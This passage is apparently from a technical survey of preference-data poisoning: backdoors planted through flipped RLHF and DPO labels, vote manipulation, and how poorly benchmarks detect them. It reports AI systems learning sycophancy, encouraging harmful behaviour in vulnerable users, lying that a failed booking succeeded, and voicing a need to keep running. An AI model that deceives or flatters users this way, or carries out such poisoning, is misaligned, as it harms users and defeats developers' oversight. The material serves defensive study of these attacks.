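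Every label here is correct, because the preferred answer was better. But a label records only which answer was preferred, so the reward model has to infer why. Since good answers usually contained "AI" and bad ones did not, the reward model learned to give answers with the word higher scores. When the team tested it on pairs that differed mainly in the word, it scored the version with "AI" higher 77% of the time.

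Both reinforcement learning and DPO then raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. The test prompts came from HH-RLHF, where most prompts do not contain "can you", so the behaviour had spread well beyond that trigger phrase. In a version without a trigger phrase, picking the best of 16 answers raised the share from 45% to 97%. The same method amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Nike and Coca-Cola, populist and militarist propaganda, and statements about the AI's need to keep running.

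The chat win rate rose along with the bias, because training also made the answers better. A team relying on win rates would have concluded that the feedback was excellent. Counting how often "AI" appeared would have revealed the problem.

This happens only when biased answers also tend to be better. When they were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 raised the share of biased answers from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise. Four independent reward models that penalized the word "AI" still amplified it, because the better answers contained it. The preference data can also pass some of the bias to other models. Hahm and colleagues used it to train two models whose use of the word was not linked to quality, and the share of answers with "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. When such pairs were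 added to ordinary HH-RLHF data at a rate of 5%, the reward model amplified the bias about as strongly as it did with the full biased dataset.

The defences tested reduced the bias only by giving up much of the improvement in quality. The table shows results from reinforcement learning with three reward models designed to resist misleading features. InfoRM is meant to discard information that does not help to predict the labels, RRM adds training pairs that mix answers from different prompts, and WARM averages several reward models into one. The win rate compares the trained assistant with the model it started from.

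| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

Collecting fresh labels on the trained assistant's answers and starting again also helped, but not until the fifth round. By then, both answers mentioned "AI" in 65% of the pairs, so the labels for those pairs no longer rewarded the word. The win rate also rose more slowly in that round.

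The team built the model behind these findings to link bias with quality, so the results do not show whether the link arises in ordinary training. Their starting model also wrote bad answers about half the time, which made the biased answers look unusually good by comparison.

The experiment shows a limit on what a team can prove by checking the labels in a suspect batch. New labelers would contradict many of the flipped labels from RankPoison, even though the paired answers were close in safety. They would confirm nearly all of the labels in *Alignment Tampering*. Best-of-Venom falls in between, because a planted answer that resembles a good one may well deserve to beat the rejected answer, which makes many of its labels defensible even though an attacker wrote the text. To find biased candidate answers, a team has to compare the content of the winners and losers and find out which model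 or person wrote them.

Choosing which preference pairs to include can teach a model an unwanted trait, even when the answers are ordinary and keep their original labels. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from a public preference dataset to transmit sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The selected pairs appear unrelated to the trait, yet DPO on them made models more sycophantic than DPO on a random selection. A supplier could therefore bias a batch without altering any records, and relabelling the pairs would not reveal the bias.

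### Whether users would notice

An assistant that mentioned Coca-Cola in every answer would probably be noticed within a day of internal testing, without a benchmark. One planted answer in *Best-of-Venom*, for example, works the drink into advice about preventing wrinkles. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that their attack can be too aggressive, and suggest that an attacker might want mentions only on certain prompts. PoisonBench includes promotion tied to a trigger. Users might also try to promote something through their votes.

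OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how recent versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users and staff noticed the habit, but no evaluation score fell. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in a check of verbal habits. Its use had risen by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

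OpenAI found the cause months later, after GPT-5.4 had made the habit more obvious. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured answers with creature words. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use the personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it picked up the habit too. The reward caused the habit by accident, without poisoned labels, but the case shows how long a promoted habit can last in a widely used product after people first notice it.

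Goblins are also unusually easy to notice. Users have little reason to complain about a slightly longer answer, a sensible product recommendation, or a political slant they share. People may also accept a strange habit if the answer is otherwise better. The human judges in *Alignment Tampering* still picked answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" because the alternatives were worse.

Individual users also have nothing to compare their answers with. Suppose an assistant names a particular painkiller in 20% of its answers about headaches, and altered labels raise this to 30%. Someone who asks five such questions a year would see the name 1.5 times on average instead of once. A team that asked the old and new assistants 1,000 headache questions each would count about 200 mentions from the old one and 300 from the new one, a difference of five standard errors.

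## Tampering that acts only when a trigger appears

A team can discover longer answers or repeated brand names by looking at ordinary answers, but a backdoor leaves most of those unchanged.

### What is left for a score to detect

Suppose a share q of the test items contains the trigger. If poisoning lowers accuracy by d on those items and by s on the rest, the average falls by

$$q\,d + (1-q)\,s$$

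The first term is diluted damage of the kind calculated earlier, and it disappears when q is zero. That leaves s, the side effect of training on altered data. A trivial backdoor and a dangerous one can have the same s.

The value of s is probably small. An ordinary flipped label conflicts with correct labels on similar prompts, so the reward model cannot fully fit both. But if an attacker adds a rare trigger to 1% of the prompts and flips only the labels on those prompts, every label with the trigger is wrong and the others are unchanged. The reward model can then fit both groups by learning one exception. It also loses 1% of its correct labels, but this has little effect if the dataset has more labels than it needs.

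*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) directly compares clean reference models with models poisoned through their pre-training text. The clean and poisoned models had matching capability at every later stage of training, including DPO. After those stages, the poisoned models never produced the planted output on the ordinary requests in the main test.

### Reward models learn a trigger from a few hundred labels

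In an early experiment on human feedback, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used about 42,500 harmlessness labels from Anthropic's public data. For a random share of them, they added a fixed word to the prompt and flipped the label, so that the more harmful answer counted as better. They trained reward models from two sizes of Llama 2, then tested each on about 2,200 pairs, with and without the word. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

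| Labels poisoned | 7B model, no trigger | 7B model, trigger | 13B model, no trigger | 13B model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Without the trigger, every poisoned version of the smaller model scored slightly higher than the clean one. Most poisoned versions of the larger model scored slightly lower. The differences are at most 1.6 points, and chance could explain them because each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

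When the trigger was present, 212 poisoned labels were enough to push accuracy below 50%. With 10% of the labels poisoned, the smaller model scored 27.2%. The clean model scored 73.1%, so a model that reversed all of its rankings would score 26.9%. The reversal was therefore almost complete. Six other triggers gave similar results.

### The assistant is harder to poison than its reward model

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage. A clean reward model scored the assistants' answers to 224 prompts. The backdoor appeared in the assistants only when at least 5% of the labels (about 2,100) were poisoned, ten times as many as it took for the reward model to start preferring harmful answers.

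Much of the gap probably comes from the extra step, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen harmful answers that the assistant already produces. Under the experiment's assumption that both stages use the same prompts, a larger poisoned share gave the assistant more chances to produce harmful answers.

With 3% of the prompts poisoned, one pass of PPO over the data failed to plant the backdoor, but two passes succeeded. Poisoning 3% also worked when the poisoned prompts all concerned murder, although the behaviour then spread little to other harmful topics. Two passes at 3% had less effect than one pass at 5%, even though the assistant was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. This is weak evidence, because repeating a prompt may teach the assistant less than adding a new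 one, and nobody varied the size of the dataset.

Without the trigger, the assistants' average harmlessness score did not change as poisoning increased, but this is a narrow test of normal behaviour. In Rando and Tramèr's sample answers, the assistants with 10% poisoning answer harmful questions that lack the trigger with only three dots. The clean assistants often answer "Sorry, what?", so the training had problems even without poisoning. Such replies are acceptable by a harmlessness score but probably would not be by a chat win rate.

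### Why the training method matters

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, repeated the attack with DPO on the same data. In their main comparison, PPO needs at least 4% poisoned labels and DPO only 0.5%. The attacker also chose the labels differently in the two cases, so these figures alone don't show that DPO is eight times as vulnerable.

The 0.5% figure applies to an attacker who first trains a model on clean data, then poisons the pairs on which that model agrees most strongly with the original label. A longer version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), reports that DPO also needs about 4 to 5% when the attacker chooses the labels at random. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers to prompts with the trigger, from 1 (refuses)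 to 5 (fully complies).

| Labels poisoned | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After two passes through the data, even selected labels had almost no effect at 0.5%, so the low threshold depends on repeated training as well as selection. It is also hard to select the right pairs without knowing which model the developer will train. Among the three models tested, the best 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and almost none of the best pairs for Llama 2 were among the best for either of the others.

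Selecting which labels to flip probably helps because DPO gives the most weight to labels that the model disagrees with, so flipping the clearest cases produces the largest updates. Rando and Tramèr found that a similar selection worked about as well as random choice on their reward models. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training a reward model first and then an assistant gives some protection against selected labels.

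The trigger made a larger difference than the training method. To get the same effect without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the data when they selected which labels to flip, and about 50% when they flipped labels at random. In that case the intact labels counteracted the flipped ones, and an attack on that scale would probably also lower pairwise accuracy.

A method designed for noisy labels does not necessarily help. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four related methods on a Llama 2 model, using triggers meant to make answers less helpful or less harmless. The average drop was 30.0 points under DPO and 28.6 under rDPO, the variant that corrects for random flips. That correction assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, but here all the errors were on prompts with the trigger. The drop was smallest under IPO, at 22.7 points.

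In another of their tests, poisoned supervised examples had a much stronger effect than poisoned preference labels. Phi-2, a small language model, mentioned a planted name in 3.6% more answers when the preference data was poisoned, and in 86.4% more when the supervised data was. Supervised training raises the probability of the planted text itself. But the effect may not generalize, since Rando and Tramèr found that supervised training on their poisoned data did not create a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics.

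### Large differences between models

PoisonBench, by Fu and colleagues, applies the same two attacks to 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. The first attack poisons 3% of HH-RLHF so that the assistant mentions Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration after a trigger. The second poisons 5% of UltraFeedback so that the trigger makes answers less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. In both, the trigger is a short everyday question at the end of the prompt.

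For the first attack, f is the share of answers that mention the planted name. The benchmark defines attack success and stealth as

$$\text{success} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{stealth} = 1 - |f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}|$$

where f_clean comes from a clean reference model. For the second attack, a reward model's rating of the targeted quality takes the place of f.

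Average success in planting names ranged from 0.7% for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9% for Qwen-1.5-14b. Size did not predict resistance, since larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 series, while the larger Yi-1.5 model was less vulnerable than the smaller one. Even training Yi-1.5-9b for up to five passes raised mentions of Tesla and Trump by less than ten points. The second attack lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered honesty by at most 12.

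Without the trigger, 19 of the 22 models mentioned the planted names at rates that were, on average, within two percentage points of the clean rate. Phi-2 and Llama-2-7b were just outside that range, and Llama-2-13b differed by 7 points. Llama-2-13b mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of its answers without the trigger, while the clean model mentioned it only three times in 8,552 answers. Anyone reading a few dozen of Llama-2-13b's answers would have noticed the behaviour even when the trigger was absent.

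The stealth score covers only the planted behaviour, so a high value does not show that general benchmark scores would stay the same. The score can also make a clear change look negligible. Qwen-1.5-14b had a stealth score of 99.45% for Tesla, a difference of 0.55 points from the clean model. The clean model mentioned Tesla twice in 8,552 answers, so the poisoned one must have mentioned it about 49 times. A team that counted names in ordinary answers could have found this backdoor without knowing the trigger. Counting would not have worked in other cases. Qwen-2.5-14b mentioned Starbucks in 72% more answers with the trigger, but its rate without the trigger changed by only 0.01 points.

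The second attack was also less well hidden in some settings. When Fu and colleagues used it to lower helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the rating without the trigger changed by 12 points under DPO and 21 under IPO. A test of ordinary helpfulness should detect a change that large.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of f rises roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, their fit is

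$$\ln f = 143\,r - 7.41$$

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the number of mentions by about four. The paper concludes that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but this line suggests little change at small shares. It predicts mentions in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.12% at a share of 0.5%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The fits are also rough. The line for Qwen-1.5-14b predicts 6.5% at a share of 3%, but the main experiment found about 65%.

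A common polite word used as the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 7 points in Llama-3-8b and 3 points in Qwen-1.5-14b, while two triggers that did not fit the surrounding text raised them by more than 93 points in both models. The most effective triggers are therefore the least likely to appear in a benchmark by accident, though they may also be easier to spot in the training data.

A backdoor can also activate on prompts that the attacker never used. Fu and colleagues added the current year to every prompt and poisoned only those dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness rating was about 63 for 2020 to 2023, 27 for the poisoned years, and 28 and 32 for 2026 and 2027. A benchmark that omits the date or uses an old one would miss this drop even if it affected every later user.

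### Poisoned data that improve a score

Teams buy data to raise their benchmark scores, so an attacker has a reason to offer data that raises them. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on supervised examples, 2 to 10% of which were poisoned. In the scenario closest to buying a batch of data, the attacker did not change the benchmark. The table gives scores before and after training, in percent.

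| Benchmark | Planted behaviour | Qwen's score | Gemma's score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Picks the first option when the options have a different format | 61.3 → 63.6 | 55.5 → 59.1 | 95.8 and 100 |
| TweetEval | Labels texts about AI as negative | 56.5 → 73.8 | 52.0 → 72.6 | 99.7 and 100 |
| FalseReject | Refuses harmless requests on two topics | 53.0 → 90.3 | 50.2 → 86.6 | 91.7 and 99.7 |

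FalseReject measures how often a model answers harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The Qwen model's score improved by 37 points, yet the model refused 92% of harmless requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the risks of drug use. The score didn't reflect these refusals because the version of the benchmark in this scenario had no questions on those two topics.

The poison did not cause these gains. Wu and colleagues compared each poisoned model with the same model before fine-tuning on MMLU and TweetEval, and with a model trained only on general examples on FalseReject, so the unpoisoned examples in the batch could account for all of the improvement. When they poisoned a larger share of the Qwen model's data, its gains on the untouched benchmarks shrank. A clean version of the data would probably have raised the scores further, but a buyer has no clean version to compare with.

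In four other scenarios, the attacker also controlled the benchmark. MMLU scores rose from below 63% to above 93%, because the developer trained on the test questions or rewritten copies of them, or because the attacker had put the same hint to the answer in the training and test questions. Across all five scenarios, two models and three benchmarks, every score rose and the attack success rate was at least 82%. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smallest gain, 2.3 points on MMLU, could partly reflect random variation between training runs.

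The attack was much weaker when it went through preference data. Wu and colleagues used DPO on a version of HH-RLHF in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. When a prompt was about AI, these pairs favoured answers that were negative about it. On new prompts about AI, the planted behaviour rose from 1% to 30% of answers in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. The models' helpfulness scores, measured against the preferred answers in the dataset, rose by 1.0 and 18.3 points respectively.

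Both models had nevertheless learned the preference. After training, they gave the planted answer a higher probability than its alternative in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. DPO rewards only this comparison. If the planted answer goes from a hundred times less likely than its alternative to ten times more likely, the loss falls sharply, but the model may still be more likely to write something else. A team that checks how a DPO model ranks suspect pairs may therefore overestimate how often the behaviour will appear in the model's answers.

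### Poison in more than one training stage

An assistant usually goes through supervised training before preference training, and the data for each stage may come from a different supplier. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the two stages separately and together in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The poisoning was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

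Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 supervised examples that taught refusal (2%) produced an attack success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then brought the rate close to zero. A team that tested only the finished assistant would have missed the poisoning, even if it had known the trigger.

With DPO, poison in the two stages added up. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rates were:

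| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference labels poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If they used all 42,500 or so harmlessness labels, the second row represents about 640 poisoned examples and the third about 450. Spreading the poison therefore reduced the number of poisoned examples by more than the percentages suggest. A check that sets a safe limit for each dataset separately could pass both datasets despite a working backdoor.

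With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect on the assistant unless the supervised data was also poisoned, and poisoning the supervised data alone was not enough either. Poisoning both worked in the three larger models but failed in the smallest.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier 5% threshold. The poisoned examples in Rando and Tramèr's supervised data may not explain the difference, since they state that the attack works without them. The later models had learned from thousands of refusals before preference training, so they may have complied with harmful requests too rarely for the poisoned reward model to reinforce compliance.

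Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it, but one of their own tests provides evidence against this. They took a Llama model with poisoned supervised training, gave it clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model, but the backdoor did not return. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived a later round of PPO with a poisoned reward model. For a team that discards a suspect batch, this is some reason to think that retraining on clean feedback can suppress a backdoor planted at an earlier stage, at least a simple one in a model of this size. The experiments tested stealth using harmlessness scores and rates of compliance on prompts without the trigger, so they do not show how much capability benchmark scores would have changed.

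## Votes from users of deployed assistants

A developer that buys preference labels chooses the prompts, hires the labelers and can ask a second person to judge the same pair. It has no such control over user votes. Anyone with an account can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, and the developer may later train on those votes.

### How a vote differs from a paid label

The voter also writes the prompt. A dishonest contractor who wants to promote a product has to wait for a pair of answers that mentions it, but a user can raise the subject at any time. Voting on answers to one's own prompts can bias honest votes too. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

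Few users vote, so those who do have a large influence. If users vote on 1% of the answers they get, someone who votes on every answer has as much influence as 100 ordinary users. At that rate, if 20,000 people a year each ask one question about a small company's software, they cast about 200 votes, and one person with several accounts could cast as many in a week. Voters may also differ from other users. Lambert thinks people obviously click thumbs-down out of frustration, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

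Usually only one user votes on a given answer, so a team cannot estimate the error rate of the votes from how often users agree. A surprising vote could come from a slip, a joke, an unusual taste or an attempt to change the model.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to train on what users send them. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Users who have opted out can still vote, and their feedback then covers the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole conversation behind a vote for up to five years and may use it for research, training and analysis of its services. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, the company may also train on chats that commercial customers report through the feedback button.

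These terms describe what the companies may do, and a company might use votes only to find weak spots in its model. Anthropic removes the link between a vote and the user's ID before using the vote. This protects privacy, but any search for one person behind many votes has to happen before that step, because afterwards 200 similar votes from one user may look just like 200 votes from different users.

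### A false claim planted with 200 votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who can only write prompts and vote could teach an assistant something false. Their simulated attacker got the model to produce the false claim in some of its answers, then voted for those answers and against the others. The team mixed 200 of these votes with 1,800 ordinary ones from UltraFeedback, then used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the mixture.

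They measured the effect mostly by having the model choose between a true statement and a planted one. They also asked open questions and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers contained the planted content. The table gives the percentage of planted answers. Where the paper states the rate before training, that rate comes first.

| Planted content | Choice between two statements | Open-ended answers |
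|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 5 → 51 or 65 | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 34 → 80.7 | No clear effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53 after training | 60 after training |

The two results for the invented animal come from two wordings of the attacker's prompts. Random guessing would pick the planted statement half the time, so the 51% shows only that the model had stopped rejecting the claim. The 65% and 80.7% suggest that it had come to favour the planted statements.

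The false facts rarely appeared in answers to open questions, which are what users mostly ask. With up to 5,000 votes, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model kept giving its usual answers about the animal and the news. With 10,000 votes, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained planted content. The poster version of *LLM Hypnosis* gives 11% for the animal and 8% for the news with large numbers of votes. The insecure code, however, appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after only 200 poisoned votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily strengthen something the model already does than contradict facts it has learned.

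The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. In the financial test, 100 poisoned votes had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false news 73% of the time when the team added 10,000 ordinary votes. However, the ordinary votes were about other subjects, so the experiment did not test whether many honest votes on the stock market would have counteracted the poisoned ones. A popular assistant also collects far more than 10,000 votes.

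The training method made a large difference. With DPO on the same data, Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11% for the choice between two statements and 5% for open-ended answers. These are far below the 51 to 65% that KTO produced, although they call the results comparable. They also do not make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase.

### What 100 questions can rule out

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the poisoned votes left the model's general abilities intact, because its scores on the TinyMMLU benchmark stayed steady. The score fell from 63.2% to 62.9% when they put the false claims directly into the training data in a preliminary experiment. It stayed around 60% in the invented-animal experiment, rose by 2% in the financial experiment and was about 70% in the code experiment.

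In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) created TinyMMLU, a 100-question substitute for MMLU. They grouped MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions by which earlier models had answered them correctly, then picked 100 to represent the groups. A statistical model uses the answers to those 100 questions to predict how the tested model would do on the rest. With their best method, the estimates for recently released models were within 1.9 points of the full MMLU score on average.

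The 1.9-point error is an average over many models, and the error for any one model can be larger. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 2.4 points. For two models with unrelated errors, the difference has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and a drop must be about 9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Two versions of the same model probably share much of their error, which would lower this threshold, but the published average is not enough to calculate by how much.

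In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) checked how often such short tests rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with about 12,000 questions. For models two points apart, no method of choosing 10 questions gave the right order more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods, including random choice, were right more than 90% of the time. They found that it often takes as many as 250 questions to rank similar models correctly at least 80% of the time.

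Ranking two models is easier than detecting damage. A true difference of 0.84 standard errors is enough to put two models in the right order 80% of the time, but a drop must be 2.8 standard errors for a team to detect it equally often. A short test that ranks models fairly well can therefore still miss a decline of several points.

A change of 0.3 points in a single run is consistent with either no real loss or a loss of a few points. Averaging many training runs would not resolve this uncertainty, because every run answers the same 100 questions.

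Hillel and colleagues trained the models for the multiple-choice tests at five times the learning rate they used for the open-ended tests, where they lowered it to keep the model from collapsing. Some of the models with steady TinyMMLU scores may therefore have written poor answers, which a multiple-choice test would not show.

Adding honest votes had a small but measurable effect on the TinyMMLU score, while adding poisoned votes had no measurable effect. The full MMLU would have measured the model's general abilities better, but it also has no questions about the animal the researchers invented.

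### Harm to a few users without an attacker

Votes can also corrupt an assistant without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to please simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 10. The team counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these votes with KTO, collected new conversations from the updated model, and repeated the process.

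In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, smoking or theft, and rated its answers highly when they encouraged the behavior. The chatbot learned to encourage it within a few rounds of training. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

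Users of a therapy chatbot probably don't all want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which only 2% of users voted for it. The assistant learned to encourage those users and kept giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups using notes on each user's character, which described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

In a further experiment, half of the users rewarded harmful answers, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. The assistant still learned to behave harmfully with users who liked red and normally with those who liked blue. The colour acts as a trigger, and Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that no attacker planted.

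The rarity of votes may help explain how so few users could have such an effect. Only 6.25% of the conversations counted as thumbs-up. If the 2% of users who wanted encouragement all gave top ratings, they could supply nearly a third of the positive examples. On a real service, too, a small group of enthusiastic voters can make up a much larger share of the votes than of the users.

Williams and colleagues then ran three public tests that they expected to reveal the problem.

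| Test | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in answers | Whether accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer | 1,070 questions, four versions each |
| Sycophancy in feedback | Whether praise for a text depends on the user's opinion of it | 210 prompts, five versions each |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Whether the model completes sentences with toxic language | 400 prompts, 25 completions each |

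Even when all users rewarded harmful answers, training often did not change these scores. When only 2% of the therapy users did so, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

A rate measured on 210 prompts has a standard error of at most 3.5 points, so the tests were large enough to detect a behaviour that had become routine. But the prompts were quiz questions, requests for feedback and unfinished sentences, which had little in common with a conversation about gambling. Testing a representative sample of therapy users would have been only slightly better, because harm to 2% of users can change an average by at most 2 points. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to prompts like those used in training.

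The team tried mixing in preference data meant to make models safer, up to 75% of the total. This made the benchmarks more misleading, because the scores improved but the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely decreased. Filtering was somewhat more effective. A second language model removed harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about the error and began to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed.

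The experiment involved no real people, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, such as a tool that fails every time. They wanted to show that such behaviour can arise, and did not measure how common it is. Five months after they published, votes from real users contributed to a harmful change in an update to ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

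On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

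The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The other changes, which involved the model's memory of past conversations and the use of fresher data, had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so how much the votes contributed is uncertain. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict votes and that this reward model was too easy for the assistant to exploit.

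A slight preference for agreement can be enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let p be the share of answers that agree with the user before training, and Δ the amount by which the average reward for agreeing exceeds the average reward for correcting the user. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, light optimisation changes the share of agreeing answers by about

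$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

If 30% of answers agree at first, Δ is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the formula gives an increase of about 10 percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.05 means that people prefer the agreeing answer only 51.2% of the time. A preference that weak would be hard to notice by reading votes, and measuring it would take thousands of comparisons. Reward gaps in favour of agreement were common in the experiments of Shapira and colleagues.

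Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations in areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

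The A/B test was a weak check on the votes because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter from their votes will do well in a test that counts those votes. A test set split from the same suspect batch of labels as the training set has the same problem. Public sycophancy benchmarks might not have helped either, since scores on two of them barely changed in the experiments of Williams and colleagues.

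OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The episode confirms that votes have directly influenced the training of a widely used assistant, and that good scores did not prevent a harmful release. But it is weak evidence of what a deliberate attacker could achieve, because the votes came from ordinary users and OpenAI did not report how many it used or how it filtered them. The change in the model's behaviour also affected so many people that the company noticed within days. Using votes to change the answers on a single subject would affect far fewer users and might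 not prompt many complaints.

### Leaderboards made of votes

Some public leaderboards calculate their scores from user votes. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, shows visitors two answers to a prompt and ranks models by the visitors' choices. Because a model's rank is calculated from these votes, it can't be used to detect false ones, even though developers may cite a high rank as evidence that their training data is good.

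When two models are close, a small number of votes can change their order. Suppose a model has won half of 10,000 comparisons against opponents of about equal strength, and a rival is 5 points ahead on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A 5-point lead corresponds to winning 50.7% of comparisons, so the model would need about 146 extra wins, or 1.5% more votes, to catch up. If it were 50 points behind, it would need about 1,670 extra wins.

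A team watching only the win rate would struggle to spot the 146 false votes, because they add just 0.7 points and a win rate based on 10,000 votes has a standard error of 0.5 points. However, casting those votes can require many more than 146 comparisons. If a site hides the models' names until after the vote and draws each pair at random from 100 models, a given model appears in only 2% of comparisons. Someone who always recognised it would still need about 7,300 comparisons to add 146 wins.

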